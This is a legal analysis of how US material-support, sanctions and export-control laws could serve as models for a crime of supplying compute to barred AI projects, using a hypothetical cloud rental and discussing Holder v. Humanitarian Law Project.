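# Material-Support and Sanctions Laws as Models for Crimes of Supplying Compute

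## What would a crime of supplying compute be, and which laws could it copy?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Suppliers provide it as chips, servers, or access rented by the hour. The most advanced systems need so much compute that most developers depend on other companies for at least part of their supply. A government that wants to stop an AI project can therefore act against the developer, its suppliers, or both. A compute-supply offense would punish a person or company that supplies compute to a barred project, meaning an AI project that a law, a government, or an international agreement forbids others to supply.

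Targeting suppliers is appealing mostly because compute depends on physical goods. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that algorithms and know-how spread easily, while computing hardware comes through a narrow, specialized supply chain. Smugglers have still got advanced chips into China despite US export bans, but authorities can try to identify a chip's seller and the seller's bank account.

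### How compute reaches a developer

The supply chain usually starts with a chip designer such as Nvidia, which pays a manufacturer, most often TSMC in Taiwan, to make the chips. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro installs them in servers, typically eight to each, and sells the servers directly or through resellers. The buyer needs a building with power and cooling, and either owns one or leases space from a data-center operator. Many buyers are cloud companies, which keep the servers and rent out time on them. Some of that time goes to resellers, which take large blocks and split them among their own customers. One company can fill several of these roles, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do.

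Suppliers vary widely in what they can learn about the end user. A chip maker knows its direct buyers but often loses track of a chip once a reseller has sold it. A server maker has a delivery address, which may belong to a freight forwarder. A data-center operator that leases out floor space knows its tenant and how much electricity the tenant uses, but normally can't log in to the tenant's machines.

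Cloud companies are in the best position to measure a customer's use of compute and cut it off. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud providers already count each customer's chip-hours for billing, can convert them into total computing operations, and can cut a customer off at any stage. A hardware seller cannot shut off chips it has sold. But a cloud provider can measure a customer's use precisely without knowing who the customer is. US providers had no duty to verify identities in 2023, which is why Egan and Heim proposed one. A provider that rents to a reseller also bills the reseller, so it may not know who is using the chips.

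Selling and renting also differ in how a criminal court would treat what the supplier learns later. A seller's act normally ends on delivery, so nothing it learns afterwards can make that sale a knowing one. A cloud company, however, keeps supplying compute throughout the rental. If it discovers on day 40 whom it is serving and leaves the chips running on day 41, it has knowingly chosen to keep supplying that customer.

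### An invented rental

Suppose a cloud company rents 1,000 chips to a reseller for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour. The chips are comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022. The reseller pays $4.32 million for 2.16 million chip-hours (1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days). Its only client is a shell company, a firm with no real business of its own, which stands in for a laboratory whose AI project the government has barred.

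The rental is mid-sized by the standards of AI training. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice, so the whole rental yields about 3 × 10^24 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The laboratory would need three or four rentals of this size to pass that threshold, and it could spread them across different cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. The threshold also becomes less meaningful over time, because by Egan's figures the compute needed to train an equivalent model halves about every eight months.

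The cloud company might or might not know any of the following:

- The reseller has only one client.
- That client is a shell, with no staff, products or history.
- The laboratory owns the shell, directs it or pays its bills.
- The government has barred the laboratory's project.
- The chips are training a large model, as opposed to running a chatbot for the public or forecasting the weather.
- Supplying a barred project is a crime.

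Some of these facts are much easier to find out than others. If the government publishes a list of barred projects, anyone can read it. The company can probably guess from its own meters that a training run is under way, since few other workloads keep a thousand chips fully busy and constantly exchanging data for weeks. The link between the shell and the laboratory is hard to find because the shell was set up to hide it.

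People in the same company may know different things about a customer. A salesperson may have heard the laboratory's name over dinner, while the engineer who watches the load has never heard of the reseller. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* (2016) explains that under federal law, corporations are criminally liable for crimes that their officers, employees or agents commit within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. What the salesperson learned could therefore matter a great deal to the company's own liability.

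### The parts of an offense

At common law every crime had a guilty act and a guilty mind. It helps to separate two further parts, the facts that make an ordinary act unlawful and the penalty. In the rental, the act is providing compute. Renting out servers is normally lawful, so the fact that makes it unlawful has to concern the recipient or the use. In this case, that fact is that the project is barred.

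Most of the argument will be about which mental state the crime should require. Under strict liability, the cloud company is liable because its chips served the laboratory, whatever it knew. Under a negligence standard, it is liable if a careful company would have found out, and under recklessness, if it saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway. A knowledge standard requires that the company knew whom it was serving, though courts generally treat willful blindness as knowledge, which means the company believed something was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A purpose standard is harder still to meet, because the company must have wanted the barred project to go forward.

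The word "willfully" in the sanctions and export crimes adds the further question of whether the supplier knew that its conduct was unlawful. "Knowingly" usually does not require this. The general rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the government must prove that the defendant knew the facts that make up the offense, but not that the defendant knew the law. A cloud company that knew everything on the list except the last item would have acted knowingly, but perhaps not willfully.

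The penalty for a compute offense would affect whether courts require proof of a mental state. Legislatures have created crimes with no mental element, but most are regulatory offenses punished by fines or short jail terms. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court treated a severe penalty as one reason to read a mental requirement into a statute that lacked one, where the defendant would otherwise have known only of "traditionally lawful conduct". Renting out servers is traditionally lawful, so if Congress wrote a compute offense with a 20-year maximum and didn't specify a mental state, courts would probably require knowledge. A legislature that wanted strict liability would have a better chance of getting it if the only penalty were a fine.

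### Why ordinary aiding and abetting may not be enough

Federal law already punishes anyone who aids or abets a federal crime as if they had committed it (18 U.S.C. § 2). A separate crime of supplying compute may not be needed if prosecutors can use this rule against the cloud company.

One difficulty is that liability for aiding a crime requires a principal crime, an offense that someone else committed. The laboratory may be in a country where its project is legal. The government may have barred the project through an order that carries no criminal penalty, or the bar may come from a treaty that Congress has not yet turned into criminal law. In any of these cases, there may be no federal crime to aid. A laboratory that has rented chips but not yet started training may also have committed no crime, even though cutting off the supply would do the most good at that stage.

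The other difficulty is intent. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an aider must act to further the crime and intend that it happen. Someone who actively takes part in a scheme with full advance knowledge of it meets that test. But the Court expressly did not decide the case of people who only incidentally make a crime easier, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun. The cloud company is much like the gun-shop owner, because it wants $4.32 million and may have no view on whether the laboratory succeeds. A conspiracy charge would not help much either, since it requires an agreement and the company has never spoken to the laboratory.

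The general rule still covers some suppliers. If the ban on the project is a criminal statute, a reseller who set up the shell and kept the laboratory's name off the paperwork faces a serious risk of conviction under existing law. The rule misses suppliers who know what their customer is doing and do not care. That gap is arguably justified, because the intent requirement lets ordinary businesses sell ordinary things without policing their customers. Anyone who proposes a separate offense has to explain why compute should be different, and the best available answer is that a large training run cannot happen without it.

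### Three laws that already punish suppliers

The two material-support statutes deal with both difficulties. Section 2339A of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 1994, punishes anyone who provides support "knowing or intending" that it will go toward preparing or carrying out one of a list of terrorist crimes. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies. Section 2339B, passed in 1996, punishes knowingly supporting a foreign terrorist organization that the government has designated (put on an official list), if the supplier knows of the designation or of the group's terrorism. The maximum is 20 years, and the prosecutor need not connect the support to any attack. Support means any property, "tangible or intangible, or service", which would cover rented chips without amendment. The Congressional Research Service quotes the House committee's reason for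 section 2339B, that resources are fungible, so money for a group's respectable activities frees an equal sum for terrorism. Compute is fungible in much the same way, because chips that a laboratory rents for harmless work free its other chips for the forbidden run.

The second model is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and then forbids dealings with particular countries, companies or people. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the lists, licenses exceptions and imposes civil penalties, even on companies that did not know they were breaking the rules. Only people who act willfully can be imprisoned, for up to 20 years. A supplier can be guilty even if the customer has committed no crime. IEEPA's use for AI is limited because the threat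 must come at least substantially from outside the United States, so barring supply to a laboratory in California would require a different statute.

Export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) focus on the thing supplied. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for certain goods, software and technology, depending on their destination, recipient and intended use. Its Entity List names foreign parties that need a license even for goods others could get without one. Willful violations also carry up to 20 years in prison. Congress can apply these penalties to a new ban by cross-reference. S. 321, a 2025 bill in the US Congress, would prohibit exports of AI technology to China and apply ECRA's criminal penalties to anyone who willfully violates the ban or aids and abets a violation. Export law developed around things that cross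 borders, so it is a weak model for cases where a customer abroad uses a chip that stays in Virginia. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer complaining of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". A US rule of November 2026 now deals with remote access.

### What Congress has proposed so far

As of December 5, 2026, Congress appears to have passed no law that bars an AI project as such, so there is no federal crime of supplying one. In its August update, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

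The nearest bill is one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who violates or circumvents the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, firms would have to submit plans to the department before starting development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

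The sponsors' summary names no offense for suppliers, and the cloud company in the invented rental neither develops nor deploys anything. A prosecutor might call the use of a shell "circumvention", but that seems to fit the reseller better than the company that rented to it. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to rely on aiding and abetting. The principal-crime problem would shrink because the ban would be a criminal statute, at least for laboratories within its reach, but the intent problem would remain. The bill could still help suppliers. If every lawful project has papers on file with the department, a cloud company can ask to see them.

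Other recent bills come at the matter from different sides:

| Bill | What it would do | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, voluntarily | Suppliers |
| S. 4214 (March 2026) | Ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable AI safeguards | Exporters |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Require the ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models | Developers |

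S. 4214 comes closest to regulating supply. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, its export ban would cover semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or large-scale training. The ban would depend on whether the buyer's country has good rules, however careful or reckless the buyer is. The kill-switch bill announced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) does not regulate suppliers. None of these bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, makes it a crime to supply compute to a barred project.

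The Sanders–Casar bill could gain a supplier offense fairly soon. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, in this case in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could add the offense then. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that it was gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority, though moderate Democrats had yet to commit.

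## Should the offense name barred projects or forbidden activities?

A supplier offense added to the Sanders–Casar bill could forbid supplying particular projects, which the government would name on a list. It could also forbid supplying a particular activity, such as training a very large model without a permit, whoever does the training. Congress had the same choice with terrorism in the 1990s and enacted both versions. Section 2339A depends on what the support is for, and section 2339B on who receives it. A compute law probably needs both as well, because each would cover cases the other misses, but the list would need stronger safeguards than the terrorism list has.

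### The two crimes, element by element

Section 2339B of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, carries a higher maximum sentence than section 2339A, even though prosecutors don't have to prove anything about how the group used the support. Under section 2339A, most of what prosecutors have to prove concerns the support's use.

| Element | Section 2339A | Section 2339B |
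|---|---|---|
| Act | Providing support, or disguising its nature, location, source or ownership | Providing support |
| Recipient | Anyone | A foreign organization that the State Department has designated |
| Use | Preparing or carrying out a listed crime, or concealing an escape afterwards | Any use |
| What the supplier must know | That the support will go toward a listed crime (intending this is also enough) | That it is supplying the group, and that the group is designated or engages in terrorism |
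| Maximum prison term | 15 years, or life if someone dies | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

Both crimes cover attempts and conspiracies, so a supplier can be guilty before delivering anything. They also share the broad definition of support, which includes money, lodging, training, communications equipment, facilities and weapons. The only exceptions are medicine and religious materials.

Section 2339B has one further exception, which lets the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, approve giving a group personnel, training or expert advice. It doesn't mention equipment or facilities, so it would be of little use to a cloud company. A compute law copied from this text would need its own licensing clause, because officials otherwise couldn't approve even a harmless rental.

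In April 2026 the federal appeals court in New York also narrowed the meaning of "service" for its part of the country. It overturned the section 2339B conviction of Akayed Ullah, who had set off a bomb in a subway station in the name of ISIS, but left his life sentence in place. Beck, Edwards and colleagues (2026) explain in *U.S. v. Ullah and the Problem With the ‘Lone Wolf’* that the majority required some real connection between the defendant and the group, and that watching its videos did not create one. A cloud company that had never spoken to the laboratory behind its customer might argue that it had no such connection either. It would probably lose, because the laboratory received the chip time, but a drafter can avoid the dispute by writing "compute" into the statute and covering supply through intermediaries.

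### How an organization gets on the list

Before designating an organization under 8 U.S.C. § 1189, the Secretary of State must find that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and that its terrorism threatens US nationals or national security, a term that includes foreign relations and economic interests. Seven days before designating the group, the Secretary sends a classified notice to congressional leaders and the relevant committees, and the Treasury can then order banks to freeze the group's assets. The ban on support takes effect when the Secretary publishes the designation in the Federal Register.

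The group then has 30 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to set the designation aside. The judges consider only the government's file, plus any classified evidence, which the group cannot see. They can strike down the designation if it is arbitrary, is unconstitutional, or lacks substantial support in the file, but it stays in force while they decide. After two years, the group can petition the Secretary to lift the designation if it has evidence that circumstances have changed. If nobody petitions, the Secretary must review the designation every five years, and no court can review the result.

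The D.C. Circuit (1999) called this statute "unique, procedurally and substantively" and rejected challenges from the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. It declined to review the finding about national security. The ACLU's *The “Foreign Terrorist Organization” Designation Scheme* calls judicial review of designations "highly limited", which seems fair. The Iranian group stayed on the list until 2012, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025).

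A supplier on trial has even less ability to contest the designation, because Section 1189(a)(8) bars a criminal defendant from questioning its validity. Courts reason that the crime is supplying a group while it is on the list, and that whether the group belongs there is a separate question for it to raise in Washington. In *United States v. Afshari* (2005), a case about fundraising for the same Iranian group, the Ninth Circuit compared the defendants to a felon caught with a gun, who cannot defend himself by attacking his old conviction. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have consistently rejected due-process objections to the bar. Courts have also rejected the argument that Congress handed its lawmaking power to the Secretary, because the required findings limit what the Secretary can do.

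This rule is tolerable for a cloud company as long as the customer can challenge its own listing. The company can check the list, stop the rental and wait. The rule is harsher when the customer has dissolved or can't afford a lawyer, because then nobody challenges the designation. Revoking the designation later doesn't help the company either, because prosecutions for earlier conduct can still go ahead.

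### What banks must do, and the version for cloud companies

Section 2339B(a)(2) gives banks and other financial institutions an extra duty. A bank that becomes aware that it holds funds in which a designated group or its agent has an interest must keep them and report them to the Treasury. If it knowingly fails to do so, it faces a civil penalty of $50,000 per violation or twice the sum it should have kept, whichever is greater. This provision doesn't require a bank to search for such funds, but a bank that learns it has them can't close the account and return the money.

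Nobody can freeze a chip-hour, because it is gone once the hour has passed. But a cloud company often holds other things a laboratory wants, especially checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model. Suppose the company in the invented rental learns the truth on day 40 of 90 and only ends the contract. The laboratory downloads its latest checkpoint and continues elsewhere with 44% of the rental's training done. A duty modeled on the banks' would require the company to stop the job, keep the files and any prepaid fees, and report. If the maximum penalty were twice the value of the rental, ignoring the duty could cost the company $8.64 million.

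The banks' duty applies "except as authorized by the Secretary", and a compute version should keep those words because investigators will sometimes want the chips left on for a week while they find out who is using them.

### Two draft offenses

A compute version of section 2339A could read:

> Whoever provides compute, or disguises who will use it or for what, knowing or intending that it will be used to prepare or carry out a forbidden training run, commits a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

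A compute version of section 2339B could read:

> Whoever knowingly provides compute, directly or through others, to a project on the published list of barred projects, knowing that the project is on the list or is carrying out a forbidden training run, commits a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The activity draft changes the concealment clause because Section 2339A punishes people who hide where support came from, but in a compute case people have more reason to hide who the customer is. Both drafts need a definition of "forbidden training run". Here, for illustration, it means training a model without a permit using more than 10^25 operations, counted across all suppliers.

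Under the activity draft, the shell company in the rental is no obstacle, because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove whose training run it was. But the rental covers less than a third of the threshold, so the cloud company would commit the offense only if it knew about the laboratory's other rentals or plans.

Under the list draft, the offense doesn't depend on how much compute the company supplies or what it is used for. Renting the laboratory a single chip to forecast the weather would be enough. But the prosecutor has to prove that the company knew, at some point while the chips were running, that the laboratory was using them.

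So a cloud company that asks no questions would probably not be guilty under either draft, unless a court found willful blindness. The reseller who set up the shell company and knew about both the laboratory and its plans would be guilty under both.

### Proving what the chips were for

The main weakness of an activity offense is that it requires evidence of end use. Beck and colleagues write that prosecutors in terrorism cases cannot use section 2339A without evidence of a specific listed crime, and that its mental element is harder to prove anyway. Money is particularly hard to follow once a group has it.

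Compute is easier to track, at least when the supplier still runs the machines and can measure their use. A chip seller has no record of how its chips are used after the sale. The buyer can use them for anything over several years, and may not have decided on the training run when it bought them. An activity offense therefore suits cloud companies much better than hardware sellers, for whom a list of barred projects is more practical.

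The list also deals with fungibility. A laboratory could use a supplier's chips for lawful work and move its own to the forbidden run, and the activity draft would miss that supplier unless it knew about the move. Congress addressed this problem in section 2339B by finding that terrorist groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution to them helps that conduct. That finding would be awkward to apply to a large company with one barred project and a hundred lawful ones. If the list named the whole company, suppliers would have to cut off its email service and its hospital customers. If it named only the project, the company could move chips to it from other teams. Listing the whole organization makes sense for a laboratory that does little besides the barred project, but the activity offense is probably the better fit for a conglomerate.

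### Shell companies and the ownership rules

Terrorist groups do change their names, and section 1189 lets the Secretary amend a designation when a group adopts an alias, merges, or dissolves and re-forms under another name. The Congressional Research Service marks 10 of the 81 groups on the September 2025 list as having had a name or alias amended. Officials also list known aliases from the start. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations; Sudan-related Designation Update* (2026), for example, gave two for the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood.

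Listing groups by name works tolerably well for those that want people to know their name. But a shell company has no reputation to protect, and its owners can register a new one in days. Before the new shell can be added to the list, somebody has to discover it, and the government has to make a finding, give Congress a week's notice and publish the amendment.

OFAC's 50 percent rule is a better answer, since it doesn't depend on names. It automatically extends sanctions to any company in which listed persons together own half or more, directly or indirectly. If one barred laboratory owned 30% of the shell and another owned 25%, the shell would be off limits even if nobody had listed it. The rule's weakness is its fixed threshold. If a barred laboratory owned 49% of the shell and its director's brother held the rest, the shell would fall outside the rule, even if the laboratory gave all the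 orders and paid all the bills.

BIS copied the test in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. A company that was at least 50 percent owned by Entity List companies, alone or together, automatically came under the same restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement*, an exporter that knew a party had a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of the stake had to get a license. That puts the burden of uncertainty on the supplier, which is usually in a better position than the government to demand documents from its customer.

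The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after trade negotiations with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. As of December 5, 2026, an Entity List restriction therefore generally applies to the listed company but not to its legally distinct subsidiaries. To keep an ownership rule from being suspended after a future trade deal, Congress would have to put it in the statute.

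For compute, the best ownership rule would cover companies that a barred project owns, controls or funds. (The November 2026 rule on remote access is instead based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.) An ownership rule would make it unlawful to rent compute to a barred project's shell company, but it wouldn't help the cloud company find out who owns the shell, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the cloud company knew about the connection.

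### New projects and fair notice

A list of barred projects is always out of date because designation takes time. The formal steps for a terrorist designation take at least a week, and officials need longer to assemble the evidence. A 90-day training run could finish before they had done so. Gaps can also open for political reasons. The State Department put Yemen's Houthis on its list of foreign terrorist organizations in January 2021, took them off four weeks later and put them back in March 2025. In between, supplying them was not a crime under section 2339B, however much the supplier knew about their attacks. An offense that names forbidden activities avoids these gaps because it covers a project from its first day.

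Lists provide fair notice better than activity offenses do because any supplier can check a published name. The notice an activity offense gives depends on its wording, and the Sanders–Casar definition would be a poor choice because a cloud company can't look at a half-trained model and decide whether it will match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The company can count operations, but an operations threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient, so some agency would need power to lower it. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to section 2339B in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), but the disputed terms described kinds of support, such as training and expert advice.

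### Could a government turn it on its opponents?

Critics have accused the Trump administration of misusing both kinds of law. In November 2025 the State Department designated four European groups over alleged ties to Antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement. Arnold & Porter (2025) describe these designations as the first of their kind. Sledge (2026), in *Trump Goes After Anonymous Email Provider in Italy*, reported that in August 2026 the administration designated as terrorist an Italian collective that provides anonymous email. So a designation can reach a supplier of ordinary online services. Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warned that false claims of foreign ties could let the government use tools built for groups like ISIS against Americans.

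Section 1189 covers only foreign organizations, and Patel warns about evasion of that limit. A list of barred AI projects might not have the limit at all, since it would probably have to include American projects. An official with a grudge could then cut a domestic company off from its suppliers, none of whom could contest the listing at trial. American laboratories would at least have a stronger claim to be heard than foreign groups. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that even foreign groups with a real presence in the United States were generally entitled to notice and a chance to respond before designation. A compute statute should expressly guarantee that hearing. It could also restore a rule that Congress dropped in 2004, under which a designation expired after two years unless the Secretary renewed it.

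Critics of section 2339A object that it needs no list of banned groups. Just Security's *How a Broadly Defined Counterterrorism Statute Could Be Abused*, published in March 2026, notes that prosecutors don't have to prove membership in any group or a terrorist motive. Its main example is the prosecution of nine people over a July 2025 protest at the Prairieland immigration detention center in Texas, where one of them allegedly shot and wounded a police officer. The listed crimes in the case include attempted murder, but also damage to government property, including spray-painting. Prosecutors had apparently not based material-support charges on damage to government property for at least a decade before 2025. The article gives carpooling to a protest as a hypothetical example of how far the government could stretch "support". It also notes that Congress in 1996 removed a clause that forbade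 investigations based solely on constitutionally protected activity. Section 2339A still has no First Amendment clause, although section 2339B does.

The reply to critics is that section 2339A always requires a link to a specific crime. Driving someone to a protest violates the section only if the driver knows or intends that the ride will help carry out a listed offense. Beck and colleagues, writing about ISIS cases and not in response to the critics, treat this requirement as a serious obstacle for prosecutors. Just Security accepts that a listed crime is necessary and that the Prairieland charges are plausible if the government's allegations are true.

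The reply is right about the law, but how well requiring a link to a specific crime protects people depends on which crimes are listed. Once the list includes minor property damage, that crime can be graffiti. A compute offense with a single forbidden activity, measured in operations, would be much harder to abuse, because few protesters could supply the compute for a 10^25-operation training run. But Congress has lengthened section 2339A's list several times since 1994, and it could also lengthen a list of forbidden AI activities.

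## What did Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project decide, and does it carry over to compute?

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could make it a crime to teach a designated foreign group how to petition the United Nations, despite Section 2339B's First Amendment clause. If the Constitution allows that, it very probably allows a ban on renting chips to a listed foreign project, since renting chips is much further from speech. The ruling is less useful to a government that wants to bar a project in its own country, because the majority left open whether Congress could ban support for domestic groups in the same way.

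### The plaintiffs and the help they offered

In 1997 the Secretary of State designated 30 foreign terrorist organizations. They included the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which wanted an independent Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE, or Tamil Tigers), which wanted a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both groups used violence but also did political and humanitarian work. According to the government, the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people, and a Tamil Tiger truck bomb had killed 100 people at Sri Lanka's central bank in 1996.

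The plaintiffs were two US citizens and six American organizations. The Humanitarian Law Project was a human rights group with consultative status at the UN, and its president, Ralph Fertig, was a retired administrative law judge. The others were a Tamil physician and five nonprofits that worked for people of Tamil descent. They sued in 1998, although none of them had been charged. The Court heard the case because the threat of prosecution was credible, given that the government had charged about 150 people under section 2339B.

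By 2010 the plaintiffs wanted to train PKK members to settle disputes peacefully through international law, teach them to petition bodies such as the UN for relief, and campaign politically for Kurds and Tamils. Their plans to help the Tigers claim tsunami aid and negotiate peace had lapsed because the Tigers had lost their war.

The original lawsuit also asked for permission to give money and other tangible aid. The lower courts rejected the claim about money, and the plaintiffs argued only about speech in the Supreme Court. The justices therefore ruled on the part of the law that was hardest for the government to defend. Chips are much more like the tangible aid that the plaintiffs had dropped from their case.

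### What the majority held

All nine justices agreed that the statute was not too vague to apply to the plaintiffs' plans. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, asked whether the statute gave a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibited. Lessons in international law plainly count as "training", which the statute defines as teaching a specific skill. The plaintiffs raised harder cases, such as a geography course, but Roberts answered that people whose own plans clearly break a law cannot challenge it for being unclear when applied to others. He added that the statute's knowledge requirement made it less vague.

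The plaintiffs also wanted the Court to require proof of intent to further terrorism, at least where the support was speech. Roberts refused because Congress had required knowledge of the group's designation or its terrorism, and had left out the intent language found in section 2339A and a 2002 statute on terrorist financing. A supplier who knows of the designation or the terrorism can therefore be guilty even if they detest the group's violence.

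Roberts read "service" more narrowly, as work done for a group in coordination with it or at its direction, partly because the statute forbids providing a service "to" the group. Someone who campaigns independently for Kurdish rights commits no crime, even if the campaign helps the PKK. Simply joining the PKK is legal too, so the majority rejected the freedom-of-association claim. The plaintiffs asked how much coordination makes advocacy a service, and whether dealing through an intermediary counts. Roberts called these questions hypothetical and left them open.

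On free speech, the government argued that the law regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally, which would have put it under "intermediate scrutiny", a fairly forgiving test. No justice accepted this. Whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said, since the law banned teaching a specific skill but allowed sharing general knowledge. The law therefore had to pass a more demanding test, which most laws fail.

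The Court upheld the law because the majority accepted that help with a terrorist group's peaceful work can further terrorism. Such help can free resources that the group then spends on violence, lend it legitimacy that helps it recruit and raise money, and strain relations with allies such as Turkey, which was fighting the PKK. Roberts also thought the lessons themselves could help the PKK, which might use peace talks to buy time before new attacks and might receive money as part of the "relief" it sought from the UN.

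The majority had little evidence. It relied mainly on Congress's finding that any contribution to foreign terrorist groups helps their crimes, and on a State Department official's affidavit that these groups don't separate charitable spending from violent spending. Roberts gave both considerable weight, reasoning that judges are poorly placed to gather facts about foreign threats and that a government trying to prevent attacks need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

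The majority closed its opinion by limiting its holding. It did not say that every future use of the statute against speech would be constitutional, or that a ban on independent advocacy would be. It also left undecided whether Congress could apply the same ban to people who help American groups.

### Breyer's dissent

In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that the plaintiffs wanted to engage in political speech, which the First Amendment protects. Coordinating that speech with a group did not remove the protection, because coordination is a form of association, which the Amendment also protects. The Court had long protected even the advocacy of crime unless the speaker meant to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed, and these plaintiffs advocated peace. To jail the plaintiffs, Breyer argued, the government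 needed strong evidence that their particular speech would help terrorists.

Justice Breyer, in dissent, found no evidence that a group could turn the plaintiffs' teaching and advocacy to terrorist ends. It is hard to see how a group could redirect a lesson in petitioning the UN the way it can redirect money, and the government's affidavit was about funds and goods. Breyer also thought the argument that coordinated speech gives a group legitimacy had "no natural stopping place", because almost any speech on a group's behalf may make it look more legitimate. Independent praise probably has a stronger effect than coordinated praise, yet the government conceded that independent praise was lawful. The Court had also protected people who joined the American Communist Party for its peaceful aims, despite findings by Congress that the party was part of a violent international movement.

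Breyer scorned the fear that the PKK would fake an interest in negotiating, which neither Congress nor the government's lawyers had raised. He also pointed out that the "relief" in question was recognition under the Geneva Conventions. He would have read the statute to cover speech and association only when the defendant knew or intended that they would help the group's terrorism. Willful blindness would have counted as knowledge. The majority replied that this was essentially section 2339A's test, and that Congress had chosen a different one for section 2339B.

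Justice Breyer's dissent would not have helped a chip supplier much. He gave money, food and "computer training" as examples of fungible support, and named computer programming as a service a group could divert to terrorism. He thought that proof of knowingly supplying a terrorist group with property, weapons or similar aid would normally be enough to convict. Probably none of the nine justices would have protected someone who knowingly rented servers to the PKK.

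### The critics and the lower courts

Cole, who represented the plaintiffs, gives the main criticism of the ruling in *The First Amendment's Borders* (2012). He calls the majority's approach "deferential strict scrutiny", meaning that the majority announced a demanding test and then accepted the government's word. No lower court had examined the affidavit under that test, so the Court would normally have sent the case back for more evidence. Instead, the majority came up with justifications that the government had never offered. On Cole's reading of the ruling, the Carter Center committed a crime in 2009 when it met Hezbollah to explain what its monitors would look for in Lebanon's elections. Cole would limit the ruling to cases that combine coordinated speech, a foreign group and national security.

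Chesney (2010), in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, compares section 2339B to an embargo on a terrorist group instead of a hostile country. If all support helps the group, a ban on nearly all support makes sense. Chesney thinks the majority was right within the narrow limits it set for itself, and notes that few if any prosecutions involved anything like the plaintiffs' plans. Chesney still considers the problem a practical one, because the threat of prosecution can deter people.

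Cole seems right about the evidence, because one affidavit that did not discuss speech is a poor basis for making speech a crime. But the embargo comparison is more useful for compute, because governments have embargoed goods for centuries without raising much of a free-speech problem.

Bricker's 2017 study, *Material Support for Terror and Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, compared 18 written opinions from before the ruling with 27 from after it to see whether the ruling changed anything. The study covers the terrorism and material-support opinions available on LexisNexis, a legal database, but leaves out cases that ended in guilty pleas without a trial.

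| | Before the 2010 ruling | After it |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment arguments that succeeded | 1 of 12 | 1 of 7 |
| Vagueness arguments that succeeded | 2 of 16 | 1 of 9 |
| First Amendment cases using strict scrutiny | 3 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| First Amendment cases using intermediate scrutiny | 7 of 12 | 1 of 7 |

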